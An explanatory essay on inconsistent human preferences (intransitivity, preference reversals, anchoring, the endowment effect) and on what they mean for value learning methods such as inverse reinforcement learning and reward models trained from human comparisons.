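# Inconsistent human preferences and the problem of learning values from choices

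## Utility functions and how machines infer them from choices

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research in which a system infers what people want from evidence such as their choices, ratings or statements, rather than having programmers specify it in code. For example, a person might guide a robot arm, or a paid rater might mark the better of two chatbot answers. Most methods borrow an assumption from economics that a person's choices reflect one consistent set of values, apart from occasional mistakes. A system that learns from choices needs some assumption like this, because if the choices point to two different sets of values, there is no single set for it to learn. People often make such conflicting choices. They ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, and they abandon plans when the time comes to act. How much harm this does depends on exactly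 what the assumption requires and how the standard methods handle choices that violate it.

### What it takes to have a utility function

A utility function is the formal version of "one consistent set of values". It gives each option one number, so that the person always prefers the option with the higher number. Suppose a person is comparing three flats. Her preferences are complete if, for any two, she either likes one better or likes them equally. They are transitive if, whenever she likes one flat at least as much as a second and the second at least as much as a third, she also likes the first at least as much as the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the basic theorem that, for a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive.

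The theorem is a modest result. If both conditions hold, the options can be ranked from worst to best, possibly with ties, and any numbers that increase with rank can represent the preferences. If 1, 2 and 3 work for the flats, so do 1, 2 and 300. Such numbers show the order of the flats, but not how much better one is than another.

It is doubtful that people's preferences are complete. Someone may have no view on whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than losing the giant panda, which is different from thinking the two losses equally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives comparisons like this one as examples of gaps that a person may never resolve, however long they reflect.

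If a utility function gives each option one number, that number also cannot change with circumstances outside the option, such as who currently owns it. *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, gives a hypothetical example of twins, Andy and Bobbie, who have identical tastes and identical jobs. They are offered two new jobs, one with a $10,000 raise and the other with an extra day of holiday each month. They are indifferent between the two, so they toss a coin, and Andy gets the job with the raise and Bobbie gets the one with the holiday. Their employer then offers each of them $500 to swap. If each job has one number, both should accept. Prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they now stand, predicts that neither will, because Andy would see the swap as losing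 $10,000, Bobbie would see it as losing twelve days off, and $500 would not make up for either loss. Experiments have found the same pattern, known as the endowment effect, in which people usually demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it.

A person's choice between two options can also depend on what else is on offer. Erna, a dinner guest in the encyclopedia's entry on preferences, declines the last apple in the basket out of politeness and has nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. No pair of numbers for "apple" and "nothing" fits both choices.

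Erna's choices become consistent again if we count "apple" and "last apple" as different options. But redescribing options in this way can make anyone's choices consistent, however erratic they are, as Johan Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He proposes counting two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. That restriction seems right, but it makes the list of options depend on a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, and a record of someone's choices does not contain that judgement.

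When the results of a choice are uncertain, it matters how strongly a person prefers each outcome as well as how she ranks them. If she ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam as holidays, whether she prefers Bangkok to a coin flip between the other two depends on how far apart the three are in her preferences. The standard way to measure this distance is with a lottery. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is at 0.75 on a scale that puts Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

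For such measurements to be consistent with each other, her preferences must meet two more conditions. Continuity requires that for any three options, some lottery between the best and the worst is as good to her as the middle one. Independence requires that if she likes B at least as much as A, she also likes a lottery between B and C at least as much as the same lottery with A in place of B, whatever C is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a person chooses as if maximising expected utility if and only if her preferences meet all four conditions. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

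In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a well-known way in which people violate Independence. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the 66% chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, many of those who took the certain sum prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Under Independence, the removal should not affect their choice, because the part removed was common to both options. Many people see nothing wrong with these choices even after someone explains the conflict.

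### The money pump

If sensible people break the conditions, defenders of the conditions need an argument that people ought to satisfy them. The best-known argument concerns preferences that run in a circle. In Gustafsson's example, three cups of coffee, A, B and C, contain one, two and three lumps of sugar. A woman cannot taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C, and when she cannot taste a difference she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between A and C, and prefers C. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

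She starts with A. A dealer offers her C in exchange for A and $1, and she accepts because she prefers C. She then pays him another $1 to trade C for B, and another $1 to trade B for A. She liked every trade when she made it, but she now has the cup she started with and is $3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the same three trades.

The story assumes that she will still pay something for each swap, however much she has already paid, and that she does not foresee the later trades. If she knows she will accept the third trade, she can work out that accepting the second means ending up with A after two more payments. She prefers C to A, so she declines the second trade and keeps C, having paid once for a cup she likes better than her first.

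Gustafsson grants the point about foresight and rearranges the offers. The dealer first invites her to pay $1 to keep A and receive no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A at no charge, and if she refuses that, C for A at no charge. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and A less $1, and she pays if she prefers A to B by more than a dollar. Had she turned down all three offers, she would have kept A for nothing. This version works because she looks ahead, which makes it much harder to dismiss. She could still avoid paying by resolving beforehand to refuse every offer and then sticking to it, though Gustafsson argues that this solution faces problems when it is spelled out in detail.

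Even if the money pump argument succeeds, it is about how preferences ought to be. It is not evidence that anyone's preferences are in fact free of cycles, and a person may have cyclic preferences all their life without ever meeting the dealer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also disputes the argument's wider conclusion, denying that rationality requires preferences to cohere globally in the way expected utility theory demands. A more practical problem for anyone trying to learn the woman's values is that the argument shows at most that she must give up one of her three preferences, without showing which one.

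### From choices to numbers

In economics, a revealed preference is one attributed to someone because of what they chose when other options were available. The idea goes back to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. A person who picks X when Y is available reveals that X is at least as good to her as Y. Erna fails the usual test of consistency, the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that a person who picks X over Y not pick Y and reject X on another occasion when she could have had either.

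If preference is defined as choice, preferences are automatically complete, because a person who must choose will choose something even when she has no view. The definition also rules out mistaken choices, since nobody can choose what they do not prefer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take preferences to be judgements that explain choices. Value learning needs this second view, on which a choice is evidence of a preference but can mislead.

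Machine learning usually represents a utility function as a reward function, which gives a number to each state or action. An agent tries to maximise its reward over time. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

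Suppose a person shows a robot how to cross a room and takes the long way around a rug. She could have walked straight across it, so the robot can discard reward functions that favor walking on the rug. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes many kinds of feedback as choices among alternatives. A demonstration is a choice from all the paths the person could have shown, and a comparison is a choice between two paths. Switching the robot off is also a choice, because she could have let it continue.

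How much of the reward function a system needs to recover depends on the purpose. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm would come close to an expert's performance even if it never recovered the expert's reward function. That is enough for copying a skill, but not for a machine that has to act on a person's values in situations she has never faced.

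"Optimal" in Ng and Russell's definition is also too strong for real people. If someone always picks the best option, each choice imposes a strict rule: the chosen option has at least as much reward as every other. One slip in the other direction and the only reward functions left are those that make the two options equal. Researchers therefore assume noisily rational choice, in which people choose better options more often and err at random. The usual formula is the softmax or Boltzmann rule:

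probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × utility of the option)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect maximisation. To learn from a choice, the machine shifts probability towards the reward functions that made that choice more likely. It multiplies each candidate function's prior probability by the probability that the formula gives to the choice under that function, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

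*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives the softmax rule by assuming that a person perceives each utility with a random disturbance, drawn from a standard Gumbel distribution, and takes whichever option then looks best. Jeon and colleagues derive it from an agent who settles for options that are good enough on average. The rule is also convenient because the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their utilities, so a third option never alters them. Erna does not fit this part of the rule either.

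With just two options, the softmax rule becomes what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper of 1952. Taking β as 1:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(utility of A − utility of B)))

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, normally uses this version. Raters see a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a number. They adjust the network so that the formula makes the raters' picks as probable as possible. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly on the reward model.

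The machine can also use the formula in reverse to infer utilities from choices. If a person picks A over B 73% of the time, the odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the machine gives A a utility about 1 higher than B's. The difference would be 0 if the person picked A half the time, and about 2 if they picked it 88% of the time.

Choice frequencies, like the lotteries von Neumann and Morgenstern used, show how much more a person values one option than another, as well as which one they prefer. But the scale of these differences is relative to how unreliably the person chooses. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the machine cannot determine from these choices alone whether someone has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weak preferences and chooses carefully.

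### Random error and systematic error

If the 27% of choices that went to B are random in the way the formula assumes, the error they cause in the estimate shrinks with more data. For a true difference of 1, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.2 after 100 choices and by about 0.02 after 10,000.

Suppose instead that a person is indifferent between A and B but always keeps whichever she already has, and that she happens to start with A in 73% of the trials. She ends up with A 73% of the time, so the machine again infers that A's utility is higher by 1. Another 10,000 such trials would make this estimate more precise but no more correct, because it reflects how often she started with A, and that bias does not average out.

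The same thing can happen across many people. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use a famous puzzle in which people judge whether Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who worries about discrimination, is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If developers train a reward model on such judgements, recruiting more raters will reinforce the wrong answer. Horter and colleagues observe that keeping β constant treats all departures from the true reward as uniform random noise, so the reward model learns the bias too.

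Ghosal and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), found that even the simple noisily rational model can approximate many known systematic biases if it learns β from the data, and that setting β too high is especially harmful. This makes sense because a machine with a lower β treats each choice as weaker evidence of what the person prefers, so a misleading choice distorts its estimate less. But if the machine has only repeated choices between two options to learn from, the option the person picks more often gets the higher utility whatever the value of β, which affects only the size of the difference.

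That matters most when a person regularly does what she would rather not do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. She nearly always picks the cigarette, so the softmax rule gives smoking a high utility, and a model that uses this utility may predict her behaviour very well. An engineer would normally catch a bad model by testing it against more behaviour, but that would not expose the mistake here.

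## Tests of whether people's choices fit any utility function

The smoker who regrets every cigarette chooses consistently, so some utility function fits her choices, even though it is the wrong one, but other people's choices fit no utility function. Economists can test for this using a record of what a person bought and at what prices, without guessing what the person likes.

### Afriat's theorem and the efficiency index

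Suppose a shopper buys only apples and pears, spending $10 a day. Pears cost more on Monday, and apples cost more on Tuesday. Each day she buys more of whichever fruit costs more.

| | Cost of 2 apples and 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples and 2 pears | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday (apples $1, pears $2) | $10 | $8 | 2 apples and 4 pears |
| Tuesday (apples $2, pears $1) | $8 | $10 | 4 apples and 2 pears |

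On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket and had $2 left for more fruit. If she always prefers more fruit to less, she must prefer Monday's basket to Tuesday's. But on Tuesday she could also have bought Monday's basket with money left over, so she must prefer Tuesday's basket to Monday's. No utilities assigned to the two baskets can therefore fit her choices on both days.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that only appear across three or more purchases. If one purchase, or a chain of them, shows that she likes basket X at least as much as basket Y, GARP requires that she never bought Y when X cost less.

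*Revealed Rationality* (2026) states a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. A finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function fits it, meaning that each basket the shopper bought has at least as much utility as any other she could have afforded. A function that gives every basket the same utility would fit any purchases, so the theorem rules it out by requiring that for every basket there is a slightly different one the shopper likes better.

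A record can also pass because her budgets made a violation impossible. If prices stayed the same and only her income rose, she could spend the money however she liked without violating GARP. A violation is possible only if the budgets cross, as they do on Monday and Tuesday, so that on each day she can afford some baskets that she can't afford on the other.

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one careless purchase in a long record can make the record fail. Afriat therefore proposed a measure of how badly a record fails, the critical cost efficiency index, which *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) describes as the most common measure of its kind. The index reduces the shopper's budget and treats each purchase as preferred only to baskets she could have bought with the smaller sum. At 90% of her budget she has $9, which is still more than the $8 price of the rejected basket,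 so the contradiction remains. At 80% she has $8, the rejected basket is no longer cheaper than her budget, and the contradiction disappears. Her index is 0.8, the largest share of the budget at which her choices are consistent. A record that satisfies GARP scores 1.

In her case, an index of 0.8 happens to correspond to wasting 20% of her money, since she could have bought the same two baskets on the opposite days for $16 instead of $20. But *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives another pair of purchases with the same index where the swap would save 35%. One of the rejected baskets there cost half the budget and the other cost 80% of it. Shrinking the budget to 80% ends the contradiction by removing one side of it, so the index doesn't reflect how far below the budget the cheaper basket was.

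Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index more carefully. An index of 0.8 means that, under some utility function, the shopper could not have done better at any purchase by spending 20% less. The index describes the best-fitting utility function, which may have little to do with her welfare.

The index is also a poor measure of how unstable someone's preferences are. Echenique imagines two consumers, Alice and Bob, who each have the same two sets of preferences. Under one set they spend 90% of their budget on one good, and under the other they spend 90% on the other good. Alice acts on one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between them. Both score 0.8, even though a machine could reasonably treat Alice's one exception in ten as a lapse, while Bob has no usual preference for it to learn.

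### A test on a Dutch panel

The best-known large test is by Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?* They recruited 1,182 adults from a Dutch online panel representative of the country's Dutch-speaking population. Each participant made 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts, choosing a position on a line on the screen each time. The slope of the line set how many points in one account they had to give up for a point in the other, and it changed at random between decisions. At the end, the computer picked one decision and then one of the two accounts, each with equal probability, and paid €0.25 for every point in that account. Participants could therefore insure themselves against a low payment by splitting their points.

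The average index was 0.881, which means Choi and colleagues had to shrink budgets by about 12% on average to remove a participant's contradictions. The average was higher, at 0.954, in an earlier laboratory experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, even though those participants each made 50 decisions and so had more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch panel, people on low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than people on high incomes, and older people scored 5.1 points lower than younger people.

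Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth, using the score of the person who mainly managed each household's finances. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more wealth, after controlling for income, education and other characteristics. Also controlling for earlier years' income barely changed the result. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the main estimate, based on only 517 households, is imprecise.

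Some of the contradictions must be slips. The analysis already allowed for one-point mouse errors, but people also miscalculate or lose interest. Yet the scores predict wealth, which they should not do if they reflected only luck in one session. Either a lasting tendency to make slips or a lasting bias might predict wealth, so a value learner cannot use this link to tell which one is present.

### Choices that go in circles

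In a simpler test, which doesn't involve budgets or prices, people choose between pairs of options, and researchers look for cycles like the one a money pump exploits. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky designed five gambles to produce such cycles. In a later replication, which used 2007 dollars, the gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $28 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40, with the chance rising by 1/24 and the prize falling by $1.40 at each step.

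Tversky suggested that people might ignore small differences in the chance of winning. Suppose someone takes the gamble with the bigger prize unless the chances differ by more than 2/24, in which case she takes the one with the better chance. She picks $28 over $26.60, because the chances differ by only 1/24. She also picks $26.60 over $23.80, where they differ by 2/24. But she picks $23.80 over $28, because its chance is 3/24 higher, so her preferences form a cycle.

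Tversky screened 18 students, kept the eight whose early answers suggested cyclic preferences, and showed them each of ten pairs of gambles 20 times. None of them chose the same way every time, so he counted a gamble as preferred if the student picked it in more than half of the trials. By this measure, he reported statistically significant cycles in five of the eight.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that the definition is the problem. They give the example of a professor who meets a student three times a week, each time choosing whichever of two places on campus is nearer to where she is teaching.

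- On Mondays the order is alumni centre, library, coffee shop.
- On Wednesdays it is library, coffee shop, alumni centre.
- On Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library.

Over the term, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although her ranking on any given day does not.

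The professor is also a hard case for a machine that assumes one utility function and softmax errors. If the student offers each pair 30 times, every place wins 30 of the 60 offers it appears in. The best-fitting utilities are then all equal, which would mean that she doesn't care where they meet, though she has a definite preference every time. The machine treats changes in what she wants as errors. It would do much better with data on which building she had just left.

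One might worry that "her preferences keep changing" could excuse any choices at all. It cannot. Take another professor, who picks A over B on 90% of occasions and B over C on 90%. If he has a transitive ranking each time, A can lose to B on at most 10% of occasions and B to C on at most another 10%, so he must prefer A to C on at least 80%. If he picks A over C only 70% of the time, changing rankings cannot explain it. In general, writing P(A over B) for the share of occasions on which he picks A over B:

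P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This professor's total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. His majority choices look perfectly orderly, so Tversky's test would have passed him.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the new condition to Tversky's eight students, six broke it in the raw numbers, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles and two other sets. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices broke the condition significantly, both from the same person. To check that the test could detect violations, they simulated choices from 1,000 patterns that break the condition, and the test caught 76.6% of them.

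Some people could still be intransitive, and in *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) think that some are. A transitive model and an intransitive one can both fit the same choices well, so failing to reject the transitive model is weak support for it. By their account, both models fit well for five of the six students in Tversky's data whose majority choices formed cycles. Bayesian methods, which compare how well rival models predicted the data, give results less favourable to transitivity. Across four replications, earlier Bayesian analyses had found strong evidence, for about a quarter of participants, against a model in which a person's ranking can change but is always transitive. In Ranyard and colleagues' own comparison, a model predicting cycles fitted best for two-thirds of the participants for whom it could make a prediction.

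Variation from trial to trial could therefore produce most, though perhaps not all, of what Tversky saw. He also chose his gambles to bring out cycles, so they are close to a worst case.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an inconsistency that is harder to attribute to chance. It involves two bets, usually called the "$-bet" and the "P-bet." As *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* describes them, the $-bet offers a fairly high payoff with a probability well below one half, and the P-bet offers a much better chance of a smaller payoff.

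In a preference reversal, a person chooses one bet over another but sets a higher selling price on the bet she rejected. Suppose the $-bet is a 30% chance of $30 and the P-bet is a 90% chance of $10. She chooses the P-bet, then says she would sell the $-bet for no less than $11 and the P-bet for no less than $8. If those prices are what the bets are worth to her, she should have chosen the $-bet.

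Economists suspected that people had not bothered to think because little was at stake, or had named high prices out of a habit of bargaining. David Grether and Charles Plott tested these explanations in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), with experiments described in its abstract as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The reversals persisted, and Collins and James (2015) describe the phenomenon as robust to all of Grether and Plott's changes of method.

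In the standard experiments, most reversals go one way, with people choosing the P-bet but putting the higher price on the $-bet. Random error would produce some reversals in each direction, so this asymmetry is evidence against it, but weaker evidence than it seems. If most people really preferred the $-bet, many of those who chose the P-bet would have done so by mistake, and they would then price the $-bet higher.

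A better check compares how often people rank the P-bet first when they choose with how often they do so when they set prices. If both tasks draw on the same preferences and are equally prone to error, the two rates should match. A gap means that either one task is noisier or pricing draws attention to the size of the payoff. Noise that is equally likely in either direction can shrink a majority for the P-bet but cannot turn it into a majority for the $-bet.

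Other evidence also suggests that the form of the question matters. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1993) found lower rates of reversal with choice tasks than with pricing tasks, both in markets and when people decided alone. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals were about equally common in both directions, which is much more like noise. So experience may remove some of the effect, at least for bets that people can play repeatedly.

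A person may be quite consistent within each task, which makes the conflict between tasks a problem for value learning. A system that only observed her choices would learn that she prefers the P-bet, while one that only asked her for prices would learn the opposite. The conflict would become apparent only when someone compared the two results.

### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) shifted people's valuations of goods by using unrelated numbers. In one experiment, business students converted the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price. For each of several products, such as wine, chocolates and computer equipment, they said whether they would buy it at that price and then stated the most they would pay for it.

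*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by the same researchers, gives the results for a bottle of 1998 Côtes du Rhône. Students with numbers in the lowest fifth valued it at $8.64 on average, while those with numbers in the highest fifth valued it at $27.91.

Social security numbers have no connection with taste in wine, so random errors should leave the two groups with much the same average price. The threefold gap means that the question itself changed the answers. The exact size of the gap comes from one set of students pricing one bottle, so it may not be typical.

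Once a student had an initial valuation, though, her later ones were sensible relative to it, and she would pay more for a product that was clearly better or larger. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". They also report that experience with a good did not reduce it, and conclude that demand curves estimated from market data need not reveal what consumers truly prefer.

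A student who started from a high number might therefore pass a test of consistency. A utility function fitted to her choices would capture her ranking of the wines fairly well, but its dollar amounts would depend partly on her social security number. A system that used this function to decide how much of her money to spend on wine would get the wrong answer, even though her choices were consistent.

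### What a perfect score leaves open

Preferences that change from one choice to the next can violate GARP, but a constant bias, like the anchored student's, need not. Choi and colleagues point out that someone who judges every outcome against a fixed reference point, and dreads falling below it, can still satisfy the axiom. So can someone who finds the decisions too complicated and follows a simple rule, though the ranking her choices reveal may then differ from her real one.

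Suppose a participant in the experiment puts every point into the blue account, whatever the slope of the line. The function "utility equals points in blue" fits her choices perfectly, so she scores 1. But on many of the lines, she gives up more than one red point for each blue point. She might take an even chance of 50 points when an even chance of 100 was available in the other account. She was probably just clicking through the experiment, since it is hard to think of anything she could want from it that would make this choice sensible. Only 29 of the 1,182 participants almost always chose the same end of the line, but milder versions of the mistake were common.

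To detect people who consistently favoured one account regardless of the money, Choi and colleagues added to each person's record a mirror image of every decision, with the accounts swapped. Each account was equally likely to pay out, so a person who cared only about the money should make the same choice with the labels reversed. The average consistency index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The lower figure assumes that an account's colour should not matter to anyone. That is surely right for coloured accounts, but the researchers could not infer it from the choices themselves, because someone who really cared about blue would also always pick blue.

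## Experiments on ownership: selling prices above buying prices

Standard economic theory predicts that a mug is worth as much to a person before she owns it as afterwards, apart from the small effect of the mug on her wealth. The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more once one owns it. Economists measure it by comparing the most she would pay to get the mug (willingness to pay) with the least she would take to give it up (willingness to accept).

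### Mugs and tokens

The best-known experiments are by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. In one, the experimenters gave a coffee mug to every other student in a classroom of 44 economics students at Cornell University. The mugs sold for $6 at the campus bookstore. Students with mugs could sell them, and students without could buy one with their own money. Each student filled in a form, marking whether they would trade at each of the listed prices.

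Standard theory predicts how many mugs should be traded without requiring anyone to know how much each student likes mugs. The 22 mugs should end up with the 22 students who value them most. Since the seating decided who got a mug, about half of those students should already have one and the other half should buy one, for about 11 trades. Over four rounds, the students made only a fifth of the expected trades. The median asking price was more than twice the median offer, and the gap did not shrink as the rounds went on.

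Before trading mugs, the same students had traded tokens under almost identical rules. The tokens were useful only because the experimenters would buy them back, at a price that differed from student to student. Over three rounds the students made 33 trades, exactly as many as the theory predicted. They evidently understood the form, and their high asking prices for the mugs did not come from a habit of bargaining, since confusion or habitual bargaining would have affected the token trades too.

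A student might still have tried to push the market price up or down. To rule this out, Kahneman and colleagues ran another experiment, with 59 students at Simon Fraser University, in which they drew the price at random from a list running from $0 to $9.50. Anyone who had agreed to trade at that price did so. Under this procedure, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, students gain nothing by misstating what a mug is worth to them, because their answers cannot change the price. Suppose a mug is worth $4 to its owner. If she asks for $6 and the price is $5, she keeps a $4 mug when she could have had $5. If she says she would take $2 and the price is $3, she gives up a $4 mug for $3. The median seller still asked for $5.75, and the median buyer offered $2.25.

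### Why the choosers matter

Sellers and buyers differ in more than ownership, because sellers have just received a free mug and buyers have not. Kahneman and colleagues therefore added a third group, "choosers", in two experiments. Choosers had no mug, and at each price they chose between receiving a mug and receiving that amount of money. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 77 students to the three groups. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. In the second, they tested 117 students and left the price tags on the mugs. The medians were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers.

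At a price of $5, a seller goes home with either a mug or $5, and so does a chooser. Their final outcomes are the same, and the only difference is that the seller already has the mug in front of her. Suppose u is a utility function over final outcomes, and write w for everything else the person owns. The medians from the first experiment then require:

seller: u(w + mug) = u(w + $7.12)

chooser: u(w + mug) = u(w + $3.12)

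If she prefers more money to less, no function can satisfy both lines. Sellers and choosers were different people, but random assignment should have made the two groups alike apart from chance, and sellers' prices were at least double choosers' in both experiments. A function could satisfy both lines if we treated "my mug" and "a mug" as different options, as we did with Erna's last apple. But the price of a mug would then depend on whether she already owned it, which makes no difference to what she takes home.

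Comparing sellers with choosers also rules out an income effect, in which people value a mug more because they are richer. Sellers were no richer than choosers, because choosers could take a mug for free. The effect would be tiny even between sellers and buyers. Suppose a student with an income of $10,000 a year would pay $3 for a mug, and that this amount rises in proportion to her income. A free $6 mug makes her 0.06% richer, which would raise the $3 by about a fifth of a cent.

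In 1989, Knetsch published an experiment that did not involve money. He gave one class mugs and later offered to swap them for Swiss chocolate bars, and he gave a second class chocolate bars and offered the opposite swap. A third class chose between the two. In the end, 89% of the students who started with mugs had a mug, compared with 56% of those who chose freely and 10% of those who started with chocolate. A machine that learned from only one of the first two classes would infer that nearly all students prefer mugs or that nearly all prefer chocolate, depending on the class.

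### Is the gap a misunderstanding?

Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, suspected that participants misunderstood how to state a price. The random-price procedure is unfamiliar, and someone used to haggling may name a high price even when it can only hurt her. Earlier experimenters had each taken some precautions against this, such as anonymity, training or practice, and Plott and Zeiler combined them. Their participants practised by pricing 14 lotteries for real money, including four that paid a fixed sum for certain, so the right price was obvious. With these controls, the gap between selling and buying prices for mugs disappeared.

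Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) published a reassessment under the same title. They pointed out that the practice lotteries, which Plott and Zeiler had not analysed, showed a significant and persistent gap. In new experiments, they again found a gap for lotteries but none for mugs.

Plott and Zeiler (2010) reply in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* that the lottery rounds were themselves the training, so participants entered them untrained. They also found many irrational prices in the lottery data, and signs that buyers and sellers had formed different beliefs about how the lotteries would turn out. If their beliefs did differ, the two groups were in effect pricing different things. This is a reasonable objection to reading the lottery gap as a difference in preferences. But if confusion about the procedure were the main cause, the gap should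 have faded with practice.

It is also unclear which part of the procedure removed the gap for mugs. Isoni and colleagues suggest that buyers may have spent more freely because they had just won money in the lotteries. They also suggest that people may have felt less of a loss because the experiment put less emphasis on buying and selling and placed the mugs differently. Plott and Zeiler reject both suggestions. But the question is hard to settle, because a procedure that reduces confusion can also reduce the feeling of giving something up.

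Most later work suggests that confusion does not explain the whole gap. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, report a failed replication of Plott and Zeiler. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* focuses on participants who had given strong evidence that they understood the random-price procedure, and concludes that misunderstanding the procedure does not explain the effect.

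Practice in real markets may matter more than practice in a laboratory. John List ran experiments at sports-card shows, where some people trade for a living and others rarely trade. He gave each person one of two items of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Inexperienced traders mostly kept what they had, while experienced traders swapped about as often as standard theory predicts. Kahneman and colleagues had predicted that people would not be reluctant to sell goods they hold for resale, which could explain why dealers part with cards easily. But an experiment List published in 2004 used mugs and chocolate bars, which card dealers do not normally stock. Trading may therefore teach people to part with things more easily, or people who get less attached to their possessions may be more likely to become dealers.

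### Two prices from the same person

Experiments with mugs cannot show whether owners ask too much or buyers offer too little, because a mug has no correct price. Lottery tickets allow a better test because their prices can be compared with expected value, the average amount a ticket would pay over many plays. *Who's biased?* (Yechiam, Ashby and Pachur, 2016) combined 35 articles on the pricing of lotteries. Selling prices were higher than buying prices by 0.58 standard deviations, a medium-sized gap by the usual conventions. Selling prices were also closer to expected value, which suggests that buyers were more biased than sellers.

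Yechiam and colleagues also checked how well people's prices ranked the lotteries from worst to best, and sellers did better than buyers at this too. Sellers' prices could have ended up near the right answer by coincidence, if dislike of risk lowered everyone's prices and ownership raised the sellers' prices back up. But adding a bit to every price would not have improved the sellers' ranking.

Most such experiments take buying prices from some people and selling prices from others. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, asked each of 4,000 US adults for both, in surveys designed to be nationally representative. A typical lottery ticket gave a 50% chance of 10,000 points, worth about $10. On average, people would sell a ticket for 90% of its expected value but would buy one for only 68%. But only about 58% of participants set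 the higher price when selling, while 12% gave the same price twice and 30% set the higher price when buying.

More surprisingly, a person's buying and selling prices were almost uncorrelated. The correlation was −0.11 after Chapman and colleagues corrected for measurement error. If everyone had a true value for the ticket and ownership simply added to it, people who liked the ticket more would give higher prices in both roles. Carelessness cannot explain the weak correlation, because the prices people gave in the same role for two different tickets had a correlation of at least 0.64. Among people who scored in the top 5% on a short intelligence test, the correlation between buying and selling prices was higher, at 0.32.

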